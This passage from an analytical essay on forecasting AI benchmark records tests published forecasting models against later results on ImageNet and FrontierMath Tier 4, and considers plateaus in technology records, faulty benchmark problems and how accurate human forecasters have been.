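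Even in hindsight it is hard to say when the break came. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024 on the capability index, five months before the first reasoning model, but to October 2024 on METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete. The index scores may explain the difference. Among models without reasoning, the record rose by only 0.3 points between March 2023 and February 2024, then by 11 points in the following year. The early scores have wide margins of error, but they suggest that some of the acceleration had a cause other than reasoning models. Epoch AI warns that the effect of reasoning models cannot be cleanly separated from that of other changes, because developers also began to use more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and more computation per answer in the same few months. A forecaster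 who had assumed "no reasoning models" in early 2024 would have had a clear condition, but it would not have excluded all of the unexpected progress.

### Stalls that ended

A breakthrough can also end a plateau that looked like a limit. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance below a certain temperature. According to AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), the record for the highest such temperature stopped rising in 1988 and didn't rise again for 27 years. In 2010, a forecaster who fitted a curve with a ceiling would have had more than two decades of flat data supporting a limit that didn't exist.

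AI Impacts found 18 plateaus in 11 series of this kind, including land speed, bridge spans and the height of buildings. They lasted from 5 to 53 years, averaging 21, and at least 13 of them ended before the data did. The researchers identified the plateaus by eye, and some of the series came from an earlier search for sudden progress, so plateaus that end may be over-represented. One explanation they offer is that engineers improve a basic design until it reaches its limit, and progress resumes only when somebody introduces another design.

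The kissing number problem is another example, from a field where AI systems now compete. The kissing number is the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions it is 12. In 11 dimensions nobody knows it, and the record is the largest arrangement found so far. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild for New Discoveries* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) traces the record's history.

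| Spheres | When | Who found the arrangement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 582 | Record for about 40 years | |
| 592 | 2022 | Mikhail Ganzhinov, a mathematician |
| 593 | 2025 | AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's coding agent |
| 594, then 604 | Spring 2026 | AI agents on EinsteinArena, a shared online platform |

For four decades, someone who predicted each year that the record would stand was always right. The record then fell four times in about as many years. AI explains only part of the change, because Ganzhinov supplied ten of the 22 additional spheres before any of the AI systems contributed. The timing of the improvements was surprising, but they were small. The step from 593 to 604 is less than 2%, so a condition based on the size of improvements would not have detected the end of the stall.

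On EinsteinArena, agents could see each other's best arrangements and discuss them. One agent took another's nearly valid arrangement of 594 spheres and reduced the overlaps to almost zero. It then noticed that the numbers describing the angles between spheres were close to simple whole numbers, and rounding them made the arrangement exactly valid. The same technique led fairly easily to 600 spheres. To get further, the agents had to search arrangements built from a wider set of numbers, where they found one with 604. *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* (Kamenetsky, 2026) still lists 604 as the record in November 2026.

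*Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in other dimensions. Its AI system set records in 19 of them, often by changing how it described the problem. In dimension 38, for example, it added 288 spheres to an arrangement that had seemed full under the earlier description, by drawing on a set of points that the earlier construction had not used.

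In dimension 49, the limit of a method can be calculated exactly. Yang and colleagues' September 2026 record starts from a known arrangement of 52,416,000 spheres. Their construction adds two spheres for each of 7,077 specially chosen lines, then two more, for a total of 52,430,156. With those lines, the construction can't produce a larger number. Less than six weeks later, Kamenetsky reported a set of 7,193 lines, which gave 232 more spheres with the same construction.

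## How forecasts compared with later results

Erdil and Sevilla used benchmark results up to November 2021, so their equation can now be compared with five more years of records. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for their equation or any other record model. Their own test, on 254 improvements hidden from the model, was not a forecast in the ordinary sense, because those improvements all came before the cutoff and the model had learned from other benchmarks whose results may have been more recent than the hidden ones.

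The two checks below are new, rough calculations that apply the published coefficients to later records on ImageNet and on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Neither benchmark is typical, because ImageNet is old and its record now improves more slowly, while AI systems solved FrontierMath Tier 4 unusually fast. The checks therefore can't give an average error for benchmarks in general.

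### ImageNet after 2021

ImageNet systems are now usually scored by top-1 accuracy, which counts only the first guess, whereas the old contest allowed five. OpenCodePapers' *Image classification on ImageNet*, a leaderboard with dated results, lists 90.2% as the best score before the cutoff. That is too low because the list omits CoAtNet-7, a Google model that reached 90.88% in June 2021. Five later scores are higher.

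| Date | System | Top-1 accuracy | Improvement (log-odds) | Median forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2022 | Model soups (ViT-G/14) | 90.94% | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| March 2022 | Model soups (BASIC-L) | 90.98% | 0.005 | 0.045 |
| May 2022 | CoCa | 91.0% | 0.002 | 0.044 |
| February 2023 | BASIC-L with Lion | 91.1% | 0.012 | 0.042 |
| November 2023 | OmniVec | 92.4% | 0.172 | 0.041 |

The first two scores come from one paper on averaging the weights of several trained versions of a network. Google's *Image-Text Pre-training with Contrastive Captioners* (2022) reports CoCa's score. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes a computer search for better training algorithms. One algorithm found this way, Lion, raised an existing model's score from 90.9% to 91.1%. *OmniVec* (2023) describes a network that learns from images, video, sound,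 text and 3D data together.

The forecasts are for a typical benchmark and assume that the record standing in November 2021 was the 14th, because the longest progression in Erdil and Sevilla's data had 14 records. The exact number matters little. Assuming it was the 20th would lower the first forecast from 0.047 to 0.038.

The first four improvements were far smaller than the equation predicts. They total 0.027, compared with a median forecast of about 0.26, and under the equation, the chance of a total that low is well under 1%. OmniVec then improved the record by four times the median forecast for a single improvement. With OmniVec included, the total is 0.199, which is not unusually low, because the chance of a total that low or lower is about one in four.

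On these five records, the no-change baseline has a smaller mean absolute error than the equation (0.040 against 0.057). This is a poor result for the equation because the test contains only improvements, which a no-change forecast always misses. The equation has a smaller root-mean-square error (0.068 against 0.077), but only because of OmniVec.

That score may not be reliable. *OmniVec* gives the network's accuracy on another dataset, Places-365, as 63.5% in a table but 61.6% in the text. The leaderboard also lists the network's successor, OmniVec2, at only 89.3% on ImageNet, though that score may have been measured without fine-tuning (further training on ImageNet itself). The first OmniVec scored 88.6% without fine-tuning. Excluding OmniVec, the record has risen by 0.22 percentage points since the cutoff.

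The four small improvements may not be real either. On ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs, a score of 91% has a standard error of 0.13 points, and all four improvements are smaller than that. CoCa's reported score beats the previous record by about ten photographs, but Google rounded that score to one decimal place, so CoCa may not have set a record.

A single missing entry can also change the result. A forecaster who relied on the leaderboard, which omitted CoAtNet-7, would have started from 90.2%. The first improvement would then have been 0.087, almost twice the median forecast, and the first four would have totalled 0.106. Under the equation, a total of 0.106 or less has roughly a one-in-seven chance, so the early records are surprising only when CoAtNet-7 is included.

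No higher score seems to have appeared in the three years since OmniVec. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports a new state of the art of 89.3% on ImageNet, but for linear probing, in which researchers leave a trained network unchanged and fit only a simple classifier to its output. Linear probing has a separate record progression, with lower scores than those of fully trained systems.

Interest in the benchmark has probably declined too. The OpenCodePapers leaderboard lists more than fifty scores above 86% dated 2022 but only ten dated 2024. These counts are only a rough guide to the number of attempts, because the leaderboard often lists several versions of one model separately and may have become less complete. Akhtar and colleagues describe most new models as close to ImageNet's ceiling. That could explain the flat record, but so could declining interest among researchers.

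### FrontierMath Tier 4

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems by professional mathematicians. Two were public, and scores counted only the other 48. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a model can run code while it works and must submit a short program that returns its answer.

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 when it launched was about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 量子位. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch AI declared the benchmark saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score as 97.6%.

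| Date | System | Score | Improvement (log-odds) | Median forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | Best at launch | about 5% | | |
| 9 October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 10% | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| 10 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 0.28 | 0.08 |
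| May 2026 | Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician | 48% | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| June 2026 (revised problems) | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 2.06 | 0.07 |
| September 2026 (revised problems) | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 1.71 | 0.06 |

Most of these scores come from Epoch AI's own tests. The October dates are those of Epoch AI's posts, as reproduced by Lightnews. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Deep Think by one problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* covers the January record, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* covers the next. The 48% comes from a paper whose authorship was unconfirmed when Tech Jack Solutions reported it, so it is unclear whether Google DeepMind or an outside body ran the test. The table may lack a record or two from the summer of 2025.

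A rise from 5% to 97.6% is an increase of about 6.65 in log-odds. Under Erdil and Sevilla's equation, a typical benchmark would take roughly 140 improvements of average size, or 490 of median size, to rise that far, but the actual rise took eight. All eight were larger than the median forecast. The first six were between 1.4 and 7 times as large, which is within the equation's 95% range, but the last two were more than 25 times as large.

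A test with 48 problems has only 49 possible scores, so systems could not set 140 records on it. GPT-5 Pro's lead of one problem was the smallest possible improvement, yet it exceeded the median forecast. The equation therefore can't describe how systems solve a test this small. But the size of the test explains only part of the forecast error, because systems that improved by one problem at a time would have set about 45 records by the time they reached the top score.

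Erdil and Sevilla's model also adjusts its forecasts using a benchmark's own history. With the variances they estimated, accounting for the six improvements up to May 2026 would have roughly doubled the forecast for the seventh improvement. With the record at 48%, the median forecast for the next record would have been 51%, with a 95% range ending at about 76%. Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, above that range.

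Advance access to the problems does not seem to explain the rapid progress. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, but Epoch AI has not shared the other 20. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the problems OpenAI had and 50% of the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% and 55%, respectively.

### Faulty problems

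The jump from 48% to 88% coincided with a change in the test. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI released a revised version on 12 June 2026 that corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven, so 19 had been faulty. Of the remaining 43 problems, 41 count towards the score.

If no system could get credit for a faulty problem, the highest possible score on the original version was between 60% and 65%, depending on whether the two public problems were among the faulty ones. Google DeepMind's system solved 23 problems. If only 29 were sound, it solved 79% of them, and the improvement to 88% was 0.63 in log-odds instead of 2.06. About two-thirds of the apparent jump would then be due to the corrections. Starting from 79%, the 95% range for the next record extends to about 93%, which includes Claude Fable 5's score.

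GPT-5.5's result supports this explanation. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on the revised version, well above every score in the table for the original. But the corrections don't explain all the recent progress. Early in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10%, and excluding the faulty problems would raise that to at most about 17%.

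Over the whole period, the corrections make little difference. They would raise the launch score from 5% to about 8%, leaving a rise of just over 6 in log-odds. Under the equation, that rise would still take more than a hundred average improvements.

GPT-6 Astra's record is harder to reconcile with the equation, because its score and Claude Fable 5's are both from the revised version. Claude Fable 5 had solved 36 of the 41 problems, and Astra solved 40, or 97.6%. The median forecast was about 89%, which is between 36 and 37 problems, and the 95% range ended at about 96%. Astra's score would have been inside the range if it had solved 39 problems (95.1%). If a later system solves all 41, the equation can't be applied to its score, because an error rate of zero has no finite log-odds.

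Epoch AI had changed the test before. In November 2025 it let models use ten times as much text per problem, because strong models kept reaching the old limit. In January 2026 it found that its grading program had rejected correct answers to one problem, including GPT-5 Pro's, and that another problem contained a mistake. It adjusted earlier scores after the January corrections, so a record progression downloaded in December would have differed slightly from one downloaded in February.

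Astra's improvement was larger still on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can find its way around unfamiliar environments. OpenAI reports 99.9% for Astra and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, the best earlier model in its comparison. The difference is 7.7 in log-odds, more than the entire rise on FrontierMath Tier 4. The scores are not fully comparable, because OpenAI changed two settings for its own model.

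But Astra did not improve every record. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, it raised the best score in the same comparison only from 95.3% to 96.0%. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools allowed, it scored 57.2%, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 65.0%. A forecaster who had known in August that a much stronger model was coming would still have had to guess which benchmarks it would improve substantially.

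### Whether benchmarks were far from their limits

Erdil and Sevilla inferred that benchmarks were generally far from their best possible values, which now looks doubtful for ImageNet. Five years of work removed at most 17% of the errors that remained in November 2021, or 2% if OmniVec is excluded. The very small improvements of 2022 and early 2023 resemble the change of regime that Erdil and Sevilla expected near a benchmark's best possible value.

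ImageNet was older and more popular than most benchmarks, and one benchmark can't refute a claim about what is generally true. Other benchmarks from 2021 had a lot of room for improvement. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, the best systems then solved fewer than one in ten, and the leading systems now score above 98% on the MATH-500 subset. Akhtar and colleagues examined benchmarks in 2026 and found nearly half saturated by their measure. That is compatible with the claim, because a benchmark can be far from its limit in one year and reach it a few years later. The claim did not cover how long benchmarks would last, and anyone who took it to mean a long time would often have been wrong.

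FrontierMath didn't exist in 2021, but it tests the reasoning behind the claim. The faulty problems probably kept the error rate above 35%, but the floor criterion implies that it can fall to zero, because a power law fitted to the six improvements on the original problems has a slope of about −0.2, far above −1. Finding this limit required checking the answers, because systems were improving so quickly that the record series showed no sign of it, even when the best system had solved 23 of perhaps 29 sound problems.

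### A limit estimated from repeated runs

Before the revision, Epoch AI had made a forecast close to the fixed-distribution model. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* uses Tiers 1 to 3, the larger and easier part of the benchmark. It counts the problems solved in at least one of 127 runs of various models. The 32 runs of GPT-5 together solved 46% of the problems, including only one that no other model had solved, so more runs of GPT-5 would evidently have added little.

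By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had scored 87% on the revised Tiers 1 to 3 in a single test, according to The Decoder. The estimate was explicitly about the models of its day, so this result doesn't refute it, but it does show how quickly such an estimate can stop being useful. There was already a hint of this in the runs, where a new kind of attempt put more problems within reach. ChatGPT Agent, the only model in the main comparison that could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other model solved.

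Faulty problems affected this estimate as well. Epoch AI later corrected 123 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and removed five. If systems could get no credit for those 128 problems, the highest possible score was about 57%. The estimated limit of less than 70% may therefore have reflected errors in the answer key as much as the models' abilities.

Counting the problems that any model has ever solved can still help forecast the next record. In January 2026, when GPT-5.2 Pro held the Tier 4 record with 31%, models had together solved 17 of the 48 problems, or 35%. The next record was 38%. The record progression doesn't include this count, because a model that solves a new problem but scores lower overall doesn't change the record.

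### Curves fitted to dates and computation

The simplest alternative to a record model is a curve of scores against dates. A straight line in log-odds through the FrontierMath Tier 4 scores of July 2025 and January 2026 gives about 85% for September 2026. That is 13 points too low, partly because of the corrected problems. It is still a much better forecast than Erdil and Sevilla's equation gives, because in their equation improvements shrink as records accumulate, which did not happen on this benchmark.

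On ImageNet, the same method errs in the other direction, giving forecasts that are too high. The record rose from 86.4% in June 2019 to 90.88% in June 2021, a pace of 0.225 a year in log-odds. At that pace, it would have reached 94.5% in November 2023 and would be about 97% now. The best reported score is 92.4%. The record equation handles this case better because it models improvements as diminishing and does not predict how many records will be set each year.

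Other researchers forecast scores from the computation used for training. Owen (2024), in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, extrapolated from smaller models to ones trained with ten times as much computation. The average error was 6 percentage points for the combined score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, but 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks. Errors on individual tasks partly cancel out in the combined score.

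Forecasts based on training computation can use every model for which that figure is known, including those that set no record. They can also estimate the score of a model that nobody has tested yet. But to forecast scores for a future date, the forecaster must also predict how much computation developers will use by then. The method also misses progress that doesn't come from more training computation. Reasoning models, for example, improved partly by computing for longer before they answered.

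Epoch AI's capability index combines results from many benchmarks, so it can place models on a common scale even when each benchmark has a short history. The record on the index was 162.5 in June 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for leading reasoning models implied a record of 166 in September. Lee gives Astra's score as 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. This is one forecast over three months, and the no-change baseline would have missed by only 3.5 points. Over two years, the June 2024 trend missed by about 20 points.

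An accurate forecast of the index doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast for a particular benchmark. Lee also calculates the index by subject. Astra scores 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167. At 14 points a year, the six-point gap between Astra's scores corresponds to about five months of progress.

### Human forecasters

Human forecasters can use anything they know, including news about unreleased models and companies' spending plans, but their benchmark forecasts have mostly been too low. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the records on MATH and the multiple-choice exam MMLU for June 2022. They predicted 12.7% on MATH, but the record was 50.3%, a miss of 1.9 in log-odds. On MMLU they predicted 57.1% and the record was 67.5%, a miss of 0.4 in log-odds.

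Users of Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, have made similar errors about FrontierMath. In October 2025, according to Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, they expected an AI system to reach 95% on FrontierMath in about 2031, and gave a 63% chance that this would happen before 2030. Less than a year later, Astra passed 95% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. Their short-term forecasts were more accurate. They gave a 4% chance that a system would score above 80% before the end of 2025, and none came close.

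Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* shows what users expected in May 2026 for the end of the year.

| Best score by the end of 2026 | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Below 50% | 12% |
| 50–60% | 15% |
| 60–70% | 30% |
| 70–80% | 27% |
| 80–90% | 12% |
| 90% or more | 4% |

The median is about 68%. The record passed 90% four months later, an outcome to which users had given one chance in 25.

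Erdil and Sevilla's equation would have produced nearly the same forecast as the bettors did. If records had kept coming at the pace of the previous ten months, there would have been four or five more by the end of 2026. Starting from 48% and adjusted to the benchmark's own history, the equation then gives a median of 65–70% for the end of the year and a roughly 5–10% chance that the record would reach 90%. The bettors' forecast was no better than this one, which was based on seven scores, even though they could also use everything they had read about new models.

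Knowing about the faulty problems would have improved both forecasts more than a better model of progress would have. Google DeepMind's system had perhaps solved 79% of the sound problems, and starting the equation from that figure gives a median close to 90% for the end of the year. The rules of the bet already allowed a revised version of comparable difficulty to count, so users had a reason to ask how many problems were faulty.

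Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, have also underestimated AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, they gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI experts gave 8.6%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of that year's six problems, enough for a gold medal.
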